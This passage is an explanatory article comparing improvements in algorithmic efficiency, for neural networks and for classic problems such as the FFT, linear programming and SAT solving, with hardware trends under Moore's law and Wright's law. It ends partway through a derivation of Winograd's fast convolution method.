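# Algorithmic efficiency in neural networks compared with Moore's law and Wright's law

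## What do Moore's law, Wright's law and algorithmic efficiency measure?

A neural network, such as an image classifier, a translation system or the language model behind a chatbot, is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The cost of reaching a given level of performance with neural networks has fallen because better chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less arithmetic for the same result. The best-known measure of progress in chips is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. Methods have no equally well-known measure, and researchers usually compare them with Moore's law by asking whether the saving from better methods has grown faster than the saving from better chips. Moore's law ties improvement to the passage of time, whereas Wright's law, which comes from aircraft manufacturing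 in the 1930s, ties it to experience, meaning the amount that people have already produced.

### Computation, training and scaling laws

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOPs count the total amount of work, while the "FLOP per second" on a chip's specification sheet is a speed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, use the approximation that training a language model takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. The largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOPs,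 according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

A neural network learns during training. It produces an output, a training algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats, for weeks or months if the network is a large language model. Inference is the use of the trained network, as when someone types a question and the model computes an answer. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so a method that lowers the cost of one can leave the cost of the other unchanged or even raise it.

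A scaling law is a fitted power law that links a network's error to the resources behind it. Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and $E$ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, each doubling of the parameters would reduce the middle term by about 19%, so each equal improvement would need a larger increase in parameters than the last. Researchers can also use a fitted curve like this to estimate how much computation an old method would have needed to reach a level of performance it was never trained to reach. Bengio and colleagues note that such patterns have held over six orders of magnitude of model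 size, but that they are observed regularities and may break at larger scales.

### Moore's law: improvement with time

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote that the "complexity for minimum component costs" had roughly doubled each year, as quoted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. He projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975. That year he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's online entry *1965*. Intel's *Press Kit* describes the law as a doubling of the number of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

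Researchers who study technology in general use a broader version, in which the unit cost of a product falls exponentially with time $t$:

$$C(t) = C_0 e^{-mt}$$

The constant $m$ sets the speed. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) explains how to get from transistor counts to cost. If the count per chip doubles and the chip costs the same, the cost per transistor halves, and cost can be compared across technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) calls progress under this version of the law "inexorable" because it depends on the date and not on anything that people control, such as research spending.

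For neural networks, arithmetic per dollar is a more relevant measure than transistor count, because arithmetic is what developers pay for. It also depends on how a chip uses its transistors, the number format it computes in and the seller's margin. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates it directly. For each quarter, it divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 chip models, by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision does not count as an improvement. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard with a November 2026 update, gives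 the same rate.

Three years is a short series, and the growth was lumpy: about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A longer comparison happens to agree with the average. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, hence about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over roughly nine years that is again a doubling every 1.7 years or so. (All of this is peak performance from specification sheets; what a real workload gets out of a chip can be quite different.)

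Most comparisons between algorithms and hardware use the older two-year doubling, which is growth of 41% a year. This rate is slower than Epoch AI's central estimate but within its uncertainty interval, so the recent chip data do not clearly rule it out.

### Wright's law: improvement with experience

In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed to build one more fell by 20%, as Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, recount. Engineers still use the relationship to project costs. The *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) has it in its usual form:

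$$C = aX^{b}, \quad b < 0$$

$C$ is the unit cost, $X$ the cumulative number of units produced, and $a$ the cost of the first unit. Doubling $X$ multiplies the cost by $2^b$ however large $X$ already is, since $a(2X)^b = 2^b \cdot aX^b$. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

$$LR = 1 - 2^{b}$$

(Machine-learning engineers use "learning rate" for the step size in training a network, which has nothing to do with this one.)

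At Wright's own learning rate of 20%, $2^b = 0.8$, so $b = \ln 0.8 / \ln 2 \approx -0.32$. After $n$ doublings the cost is $(1 - LR)^n$ times the original, so ten doublings reduce it to $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, or about 11% of the original. If the first unit cost 1,000 dollars, the 1,024th costs 107 dollars. The first of those doublings took one extra unit and the tenth took 512, so costs fall more and more slowly at a factory with constant output. *From Sputnik to Starship* found a similar exponent, about −0.34, for the cost per kilogram of space launches, which is a learning rate of 21%.

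If every factory closed for five years, cost would keep falling under Moore's law but stay the same under Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, note that a forecast using Moore's law needs a date, while one using Wright's law needs an estimate of future experience (cumulative production). When cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, both laws give the same cost curve.

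Wright's law also requires its user to choose what to use for $X$, which Moore's law does not. Ouassou and colleagues list installed capacity, number of units and total output as candidates in the energy industry. An algorithm has no production line, so anyone applying Wright's law to algorithms has to decide first what counts as experience.

### Algorithmic efficiency and the compute-equivalent gain

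Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. For a classic problem such as sorting, computer scientists can work it out on paper. Quicksort takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps on average to sort $n$ items, while many other methods take on the order of $n^2$. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) argue that this is impractical for neural networks, whose solutions are approximate and whose tasks have no clear measure of difficulty. They instead fix a score, train older and newer networks until each reaches it, and count the FLOPs used. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they found that the FLOPs needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

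Researchers can also hold computation fixed and measure how much performance rises, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. Gains in performance are harder to compare than reductions in computation, which have a common unit. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points.

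The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as the multiple of training computation that would raise performance by the same amount. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculate it by comparing a model's performance with and without the improvement, keeping the training computation $C$ the same. They then estimate the computation $C'$ at which the unimproved model would have performed as well as the improved one. The gain is $C'/C$. If the improved model matches an ordinary one trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5.

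Davidson and colleagues can often give only a lower bound on the gain, because nobody has trained an unimproved model large enough to match the improved one. Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the gain on those benchmarks was above 20. The gain counts only training computation, so it can overstate a method's efficiency. Having a model generate 100 solutions to a maths problem and a second model choose among them had a gain above 26 on one benchmark, but inference took about 200 times as much computation.

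There is a further complication, which is that the gain may depend on how much computation one starts with. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function $f(C)$: the new method with computation $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with computation $C$. Suppose the old method's error (above the floor) falls as $C^{-p}$ and the new one's as $C^{-q}$. Setting the two errors equal gives

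$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

If the exponents are equal, $f$ is a constant, and "five times more efficient" fully describes the improvement. With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.06$, the gain grows as the sixth root of $C$, so a thousand times more computation makes it about 3.2 times larger. A change of method like this is a scale-dependent improvement, which can't be described by a single number.

Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. Hernandez and Brown estimate that between 2012 and 2018 the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency on ImageNet rose 25-fold, which multiply to a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. By this estimate, matching the largest systems of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times the computation of 2012's largest run. They reasonably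 call the estimate speculative, because the 25-fold figure comes from a single image task and the largest runs of 2018 were mostly for other tasks.

### Converting between rates

Researchers report progress as a halving time, a yearly factor or a total factor over a period. If the computation needed for a fixed result halves every $T$ months, the yearly factor is $g = 2^{12/T}$ and the total over $n$ years is $g^n$. For example, a halving time of eight months gives a yearly factor of $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$. Conversely, a total factor $F$ over $n$ years means $g = F^{1/n}$ and $T = 12n \ln 2 / \ln F$. The same formulas apply to doubling times. The last column below assumes that each rate holds for ten years.

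| Trend | Doubling or halving time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, two-year doubling | 24 months | 1.41 | 32 |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 1.49 | 54 |
| Computation for fixed language-model performance (Ho and colleagues) | about 8 months | 2.8 | about 33,000 |
| Computation in frontier language-model training since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | 5 | about 10 million |

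Small differences in the halving time compound into large differences in efficiency. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Efficiency would grow by a factor of 5.3 a year at the short end of that range and 1.8 at the long end. Over ten years, those rates would compound to factors of 17 million and 380.

### Combining hardware and algorithms

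The cost of a training run in dollars is the number of FLOPs it needs divided by the number of FLOPs a dollar buys. Better algorithms reduce the first number and better chips increase the second, so researchers multiply the two gains. If the FLOPs needed fall 2.8-fold in a year and the FLOPs per dollar rise 1.49-fold, the cost falls about 4.2-fold.

The multiplication is exact only if the new method uses the chips as well as the old one did. A method with half the operations saves no time if the chip sits idle for the other half, waiting for data from memory. The price of training also depends on more than chips and algorithms. Hernandez and Brown give two figures for training an image classifier to 92.9% accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five guesses). The number of FLOPs required fell 10-fold in four years. Entrants to a public contest cut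 the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year, because the price also reflects cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip.

No one can check whether algorithms have outpaced Moore's law without first specifying the task, the level of performance and the unit. The task matters because the same change can produce very different gains on different tasks. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, further training on carefully cleaned scientific text produced a gain of about 5 times on general science benchmarks and more than 67 times on mathematics.

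Savings need to be measured at a fixed level of performance, because improvements in performance can hide them. McNerney and colleagues give the example of the Model T Ford, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well until Ford switched to better and more expensive cars. Similarly, Epoch AI finds that the cost of training the leading language models rises 3.5-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach.

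A comparison must specify its unit, because the contest result shows how much measurements in FLOPs and dollars can differ, and measurements in seconds can differ from both. It must also specify the hardware trend. An algorithm that improved by a factor of 1.45 a year would improve faster than the two-year doubling of transistors but slower than the recent trend in chip performance per dollar.

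## Have faster algorithms outpaced hardware in computing generally?

Computer scientists were comparing gains from algorithms with gains from hardware long before neural networks became expensive. Hardware has improved faster for most textbook problems of moderate size, but algorithms have improved faster for a minority, sometimes by enormous factors. Most of the famous claims about algorithms come from this minority. The standard example is the fast Fourier transform (FFT), whose gain anyone can calculate by counting operations.

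### The fast Fourier transform

A discrete Fourier transform takes $N$ evenly spaced measurements of a signal, such as $N$ samples of a sound, and computes how strongly each of $N$ frequencies is present in it. If the measurements are $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the result for frequency $k$ is

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, \omega^{nk}, \qquad \omega = e^{-2\pi i/N}$$

Here $\omega$ is a complex number whose powers step around a circle and return to 1 after $N$ steps. Each of the $N$ values $X_k$ takes about $N$ multiplications and additions, so the direct calculation takes about $N^2$ operations.

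The FFT produces the same numbers with less work. If $N$ is even, one can separate the terms with even $n$ from the terms with odd $n$:

$$X_k = \sum_{m=0}^{N/2-1} x_{2m}\, \omega^{2mk} + \omega^k \sum_{m=0}^{N/2-1} x_{2m+1}\, \omega^{2mk} = E_k + \omega^k O_k$$

Since $\omega^2$ goes around the circle in $N/2$ steps, $E_k$ and $O_k$ are themselves Fourier transforms, each of only $N/2$ measurements. Their values also repeat after $N/2$ steps, and $\omega^{N/2} = -1$, so

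$$X_{k+N/2} = E_k - \omega^k O_k$$

The two half-length transforms therefore give all $N$ results after about $N$ further operations to combine them. The transforms themselves take $2(N/2)^2 = N^2/2$ operations, so a single split saves almost half the work. If $N$ is a power of two, the halves can be split in the same way, then the quarters, and so on down to single measurements. There are $\log_2 N$ rounds, each needing about $N$ operations to combine results, for a total of about $N \log_2 N$.

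For $N = 1{,}024$ the direct method takes about 1,050,000 operations and the FFT about 10,240, which is 102 times fewer. This is 6.7 doublings, or some 13 years of Moore's law at two years per doubling. (The FFT needs only about half that many multiplications, so counting multiplications alone would add one more doubling and two more years.)

Shaw and Richards, in *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability* (2004), estimated that fast algorithms for transforms of 4 to 16,384 points gave a gain equal to anywhere from one year to more than 20 years of hardware improvement, depending on $N$. They compare the discovery of a fast algorithm to a "worm-hole" because users immediately get a gain they would otherwise have waited years for, and the wait avoided is longer for larger problems. The timing of such discoveries is unpredictable, unlike hardware improvement,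 but once an algorithm exists, its saving is a predictable function of the size of the problem. In the slides of their talk, they add that a generation of hardware stays useful for three years or less and an algorithm for ten or more. They chose their examples to support their argument for more spending on algorithm research.

Expressing a one-time algorithmic gain in years of hardware improvement can make it look like a rate of progress. James Cooley and John Tukey published the modern FFT in 1965, the year of Moore's article. At two years per doubling, hardware had matched the FFT's gain on a 1,024-point transform by about 1978 and had improved a millionfold by 2005. The FFT gives a millionfold saving only on a transform of about 26 million points. Its gain still multiplies whatever the hardware provides, but researchers have to keep finding new gains of this kind for algorithms to keep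 pace with hardware over decades.

### Fields where the jumps kept coming

Researchers kept finding faster algorithms for elliptic partial differential equations, which describe steady states such as the final distribution of heat in a solid block. A computer solves such an equation by dividing the block into a grid of $N \times N \times N$ points and calculating a value at each. Shaw and Richards cite a record that Jon Bentley compiled in 1984, which shows that successive methods reduced the number of operations by a factor of about $N^4/60$ between 1945 and 1985.

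For $N = 64$ the factor is about 280,000, which Shaw and Richards call "on par" with the improvement in chips. Forty years of two-year doublings would give about 1,050,000, so at this size the algorithms are somewhat behind. The two gains are equal at $N \approx 89$. The algorithmic gain is only 17,000 at $N = 32$ but 4.5 million at $N = 128$, so whether algorithms beat Moore's law here depends on how fine a grid one chooses. A solution consists of $N^3$ values, so no method can take fewer than about $N^3$ operations. For the standard equation of this type, the best methods already need only a fixed number of operations per point.

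The most quoted example comes from linear programming, which finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints when the cost and the constraints are all weighted sums. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers (PCAST), made famous a case from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. Sherry and Thompson quote the passage in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, an improvement of 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

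The 82-year figure is an estimate, and it seems to come from an experiment. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes how Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers (programs for such problems), took a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables and ran old and new versions of the solver CPLEX on one ordinary computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the first. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to allow for the slower computers of 1988, gives 82 years.

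This model was unusually favourable to algorithms. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that algorithms improved by an average factor of 3,300 across a set of linear programs between 1988 and 2004, about one-thirteenth of the gain in Grötschel's example. Machines improved by a factor of 1,600 over the same period. Bixby describes the algorithmic gain as "far in excess" of the gain from machines, but the yearly rates were fairly close, at 66% and 59%. They were no longer close by 2012, because the standard algorithms had barely improved since 2004.

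Mixed-integer programming is the harder version in which some variables must be whole numbers, because a company cannot open half a factory. Here algorithms have a much better record. In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, going back to 1991, on identical machines and 1,892 real problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He took the average speed-up from each version to the next and multiplied these averages together, which gave a factor of more than 29,000. The largest step, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers went through some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had mostly ignored and built in as much of it as they could. (So the timing of the gains partly reflects when companies got around to using ideas, as opposed to when researchers had them.)

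Gurobi, a newer solver that started out about level with CPLEX, improved by another factor of 16.2 by 2012. Hernandez and Brown round the combined gain to a factor of 500,000 in about 20 years, a doubling every 13 months, and estimate that Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500 over the same period. They say they know of no related field with faster measured gains, but point out that Bixby, as chief executive of Gurobi, had a reason to show large progress. The time limit, however, biases the measured gain downward, because Bixby counted an old solver that had found no optimum after 30,000 seconds as having finished at that moment.

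### How much faster did the hardware get?

For mixed-integer programming, the answer depends on the estimate of hardware progress, and published estimates differ widely. By 2015, Bixby estimated that solver software had become more than 1.1 million times faster since 1991. He calculated that a 2015 solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a 2015 machine, which implies that machines had become some 2,800 times faster. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on these solvers, gives a similar software speedup of 780,000-fold but a hardware speedup of about 570,000-fold between 1993 and 2015, which makes the two gains nearly equal.

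The larger figure roughly matches the growth of the world's fastest supercomputer over those years, which came partly from buying more processors. The smaller figure is probably closer to what someone running a solver on a single machine experienced, and that user clearly gained more from algorithms than from hardware.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the gains from both hardware and algorithms. Hardware made solvers about 20 times faster over the two decades, while algorithms made them on average about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs. Hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms in linear programming but less in mixed-integer programming. All of these gains fell far short of the factor of about 1,000 that Moore's law would give with doublings every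 two years. The gains from algorithms varied greatly between problems. Koch and colleagues think the averages understate algorithmic progress, because the old solvers could not solve many of the problems that now take seconds.

More recent progress is harder to divide between algorithms and hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the total speed-up of mixed-integer solvers, including hardware gains, at three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s. It adds that linear programming is still getting faster as developers learn to use graphics processors effectively.

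*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested algorithms for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The researchers ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, so they did not need a separate hardware figure. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the weakest and strongest solvers in each group solved.

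| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37 to 73 | 77 to 106 |
| 2019 computer | 71 to 93 | 188 to 195 |

In the most direct test of algorithms against hardware in any of these fields, new solvers on the old computer did only slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Combining both improvements helped much more than either did alone. One reason may be that developers design solvers around the features of current chips, which Fichte and colleagues acknowledge makes it impossible to separate the two effects completely. The time limit could also produce this pattern, because a problem that needs both speed-ups to finish within 15 minutes goes unsolved with only one.

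Fichte and colleagues warn that their result might not hold for other collections of test problems. They rejected one older collection because a modern solver finished almost every problem in it in under a second, and recent competition problems because many were too large for the 1999 machine.

### Surveys of many problems

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveys several fields, so its findings depend less on any one example. It covers Boolean satisfiability (SAT), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes linear and mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of this. The split was similar for the board game Go and for a number of physics simulations. The factoring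 record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, but researchers were also using vastly more computation, and Grace could not tell how much of the growth came from better methods.

Grace estimated that, overall, gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. On this estimate, algorithms have at best matched hardware. The estimate involves a lot of judgement. For chess and Go, Grace had to work out how much a doubling of hardware improves play and attribute the rest of the improvement to software. Grace also considered the estimate optimistic, because people write about the areas that are improving quickly.

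SAT shows how strong this effect can be. Solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year in the regular competitions, but much faster in surveys whose authors picked the test problems afterwards. Grace trusted the competitions more and judged that Grötschel's linear-programming example "was very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, came much closer to a representative sample. They object that the presidential advisers drew a conclusion about "many areas" of computing from linear solvers alone. Sherry and Thompson compiled their list from 57 textbooks in 11 subfields of computer science, using one per subfield per decade since the 1960s where such books existed. They kept the problems that a textbook author had thought important enough to discuss and that at least one research paper had addressed. This gave 113 "algorithm families",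 each made up of all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They traced the families' histories through a total of 1,137 research papers.

They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it reduced the growth of the worst-case number of operations with problem size $n$, for example from $n^2$ to $n \log n$. If the count fell from $\text{Ops}_i(n)$ to $\text{Ops}_j(n)$ over $t$ years, the yearly improvement was

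$$\left(\frac{\text{Ops}_i(n)}{\text{Ops}_j(n)}\right)^{1/t} - 1$$

For hardware they used scores on SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017. This captures what programs gained from faster chips better than transistor counts do. They could compare 110 of the families:

| Problem size $n$ | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family per year |
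|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Even at a billion items, then, hardware beat the algorithms in most families. The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion.

Improvement also varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement at any of these sizes. In some, researchers may have found the best possible algorithm early, and others may have attracted little attention or remained intractable. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. For most of these, the first algorithm took exponential time, so that each additional item multiplied the work, and a later one took polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. At $n = 100$, an algorithm with $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$ of them and one with $n^3$ steps needs a million, a difference too large for any plausible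 hardware progress to make up.

Improvements usually came in a few large steps, as with the FFT. Another example is the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander had a method that took on the order of $n^3$ operations. By 1982 he and others had reduced this to $n^2$, then $n \log n$, then $n$, and it has not fallen since. For a list of a million numbers, the total reduction is about a trillionfold. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

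Counting only the growth with $n$ ignores constant factors, which can make a theoretically fast algorithm useless in practice. The best-known example is a family of fast methods for multiplying matrices, which nobody uses because their constants are so large. Sherry and Thompson checked for this by reconstructing the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found nearly the same improvements. They concede that constant factors might matter more in the remaining families, since the steps of complicated algorithms are harder to count and their constants are more likely to be large.

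### How the choice of problem and size affects the answer

If nearly half of all problems saw no progress and one in seven saw astronomical progress, a handful of well-known examples can support almost any claim about algorithms in general. People mostly remember examples with large gains, because large gains make an algorithm famous. This selection can happen more than once. Mixed-integer programming became a standard example because it had improved so much, and Grötschel's model had improved much more than the average linear program. Sherry and Thompson's reliance on textbooks also introduces selection, but less of it, because textbooks also cover problems whose algorithms have not changed in decades.

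The choice of $n$ can matter as much as the choice of problem. In the family of algorithms for finding the nearest neighbour of a point, the total improvement is about 15 times for 100 items and about 4 million times for 100 million. Whenever the newer algorithm's operation count grows more slowly with $n$, there is some size beyond which it beats any fixed amount of hardware progress. An advocate of algorithms can always pick a larger $n$. (Gains that grow with scale also complicate the measurement of progress in language models.)

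It isn't obvious which problem size gives a fair measure of progress. In the mid-1980s, according to Bixby, an airline's linear program with 4,420 constraints was considered "unsolvable". The model in Grötschel's example has about 90 times as many constraints. Nobody in 1988 would have attempted it, so the factor of 43,000 measures a saving on a task that people took on only because solvers and computers had improved. Economists face the same difficulty with price indices, which differ depending on whether they track the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now. For a planner in 1988, the relevant gain is on problems of the size that planners then solved, and it was probably a good deal smaller. By 2003 large models were routine, and the large factor was real for people who needed to solve them. Sherry and Thompson similarly defend the use of large $n$ on the grounds that data analysis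 and machine learning involve very large datasets.

Sherry and Thompson's method understates algorithmic progress, in some cases by a lot. Bixby's slides credit the 43,500-fold speed-up to the primal simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The gain came from decades of better implementation, which a survey of worst-case growth rates would miss entirely. Sherry and Thompson also count a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, reasoning that large problems remain out of reach in the worst case. All known algorithms for mixed-integer programming take exponential time in the worst case, so Bixby's factor of 500,000 would count as no improvement under this rule. Some of the algorithm families that look stagnant may therefore have improved a great deal on the problems people solve in practice.

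The survey also excludes algorithms that give approximate answers, which rules out neural networks, and those that save memory or spread the same work over more processors. It is good evidence that hardware has improved faster than the typical exact algorithm at moderate problem sizes, but it gives only a rough starting estimate for neural networks.

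## How much have fast transforms speeded up neural networks?

Fast transforms have made some layers of neural networks more than ten times faster, but they have usually made whole networks only 1.1 to 3 times faster. Each gain was a one-time improvement to one kind of layer, and several shrank when designers changed the layers or manufacturers changed the chips. Fast transforms explain little of the long-run fall in the computation that neural networks need, partly because the usual way of counting FLOPs ignores them.

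### Convolution by Fourier transform

Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, and the sums form a new image called a feature map. A layer with $f$ input maps and $f'$ output maps has a separate kernel for every pair, and output map $j$ is

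$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{f} x_i * w_{ji}$$

where $*$ stands for the sliding operation, convolution. If the maps are $n \times n$ pixels and the kernels $k \times k$, each output map is $n' = n-k+1$ pixels wide. For a batch of $S$ images the direct method takes

$$S f f' n'^2 k^2$$

operations.

The convolution theorem offers another route. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, then

$$\mathcal{F}(x * w) = \mathcal{F}(x) \cdot \mathcal{F}(w)$$

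where the dot means multiplying matching entries. One can therefore transform the image and the kernel, multiply them entry by entry, and transform back. (Strictly, this gives a convolution that wraps around the edges of the image, so one discards the outputs near the edges.)

For a single small kernel, the Fourier method is less efficient than direct convolution. *Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs* (Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun, 2013) gives its operation count for an $n \times n$ image as $6Cn^2 \log n + 4n^2$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the FFT. The first term covers three transforms and the second covers the complex products. With a 32×32 image and a 3×3 kernel, the direct method takes 8,100 operations, while the Fourier method takes 4,096 for the products and $30{,}720\,C$ for the transforms.

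Their contribution was to notice that a layer convolves every input map with many kernels, so each transform can serve many times. The method transforms each input map and each kernel once, does all the multiplying and summing on the transformed versions, and transforms only the finished output maps back. The total is

$$2Cn^2 \log n\,(Sf + ff' + Sf') + 4Sff'n^2$$

A layer with 384 input maps, 384 output maps and a batch of 128 images involves 18.9 million convolutions but about 246,000 transforms, roughly one for every 77 convolutions. The products then account for most of the computation, and the saving over the direct method approaches $n'^2k^2/4n^2$. On a 32-pixel image, this is a factor of 14 for an 11×11 kernel and 2 for a 3×3 kernel. The saving shrinks as $k$ falls because the direct method needs less computation for smaller kernels, while the Fourier method still pads every kernel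 to the size of the image before transforming it.

The measurements show the same pattern. One training step on a layer with 11×11 kernels took 44 milliseconds with the direct method and 5 with the Fourier method. For a layer with 3×3 kernels, the times were 215 and 212 milliseconds. The layers also differed in the number and size of their maps. A small network built from five such layers took 867 milliseconds per step with the Fourier method, compared with 1,756 and 2,495 for two direct implementations. The Fourier method was therefore about nine times as fast on the best layer, but only about two or three times as fast on the network.

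The gap was wider in Facebook's follow-up, *Fast Convolutional Nets with fbfft* (2014). Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues first built Fourier convolution on cuFFT, Nvidia's FFT library, then replaced cuFFT with their own code, fbfft, which suits the small transforms that neural networks need. They compared the cuFFT version with Nvidia's direct-convolution library, cuDNN, on 8,232 made-up layers. The largest speedup was 23.5 times, with 13×13 kernels. The best speedups were 5.3 times with 5×5 kernels and 1.84 times with 3×3 kernels, and the Fourier method did poorly on most 3×3 layers.

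The Fourier version sped up the convolutional layers of two real networks by 1.65 times (AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest) and 1.3 times (OverFeat) compared with cuDNN. Compared with cuda-convnet2, another direct implementation, the gains were only 8% and 4%. Vasilache and colleagues used cuDNN for the first layer of each network, because that layer skips positions as it slides its kernels and the Fourier version did not support this. The fbfft code made convolutions with 3×3 kernels about 1.5 times faster than the cuFFT version, a worthwhile gain but far below 23.5 times.

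### Winograd's method and the move to small kernels

By 2015 the best image networks used 3×3 kernels throughout, because many layers of small kernels gave better accuracy with fewer weights than a few layers of large ones. The switch to small kernels was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and it removed most of the cases where Fourier convolution had an advantage.

Lavin and Gray (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned to a method for short filters that Shmuel Winograd had documented by 1980. The smallest case, $F(2,3)$, computes two outputs of a one-dimensional filter with three weights. If the inputs are $d_0, \dots, d_3$ and the weights $g_0, g_1, g_2$, the outputs are $d_0g_0 + d_1g_1 + d_2g_2$ and $d_1g_0 + d_2g_1 + d_3g_2$, which normally take six multiplications. Winograd's method first combines the weights into $u = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_0 + g_1 + g_2)$ and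 $v = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_0 - g_1 + g_2)$, and then needs only four:

$$m_1 = g_0\,(d_0 - d_2) \qquad m_2 = u\,(d_1 + d_2)$$

$$m_3 = v\,(d_2 - d_1) \qquad m_4 = g_2\,(d_1 - d_3)$$

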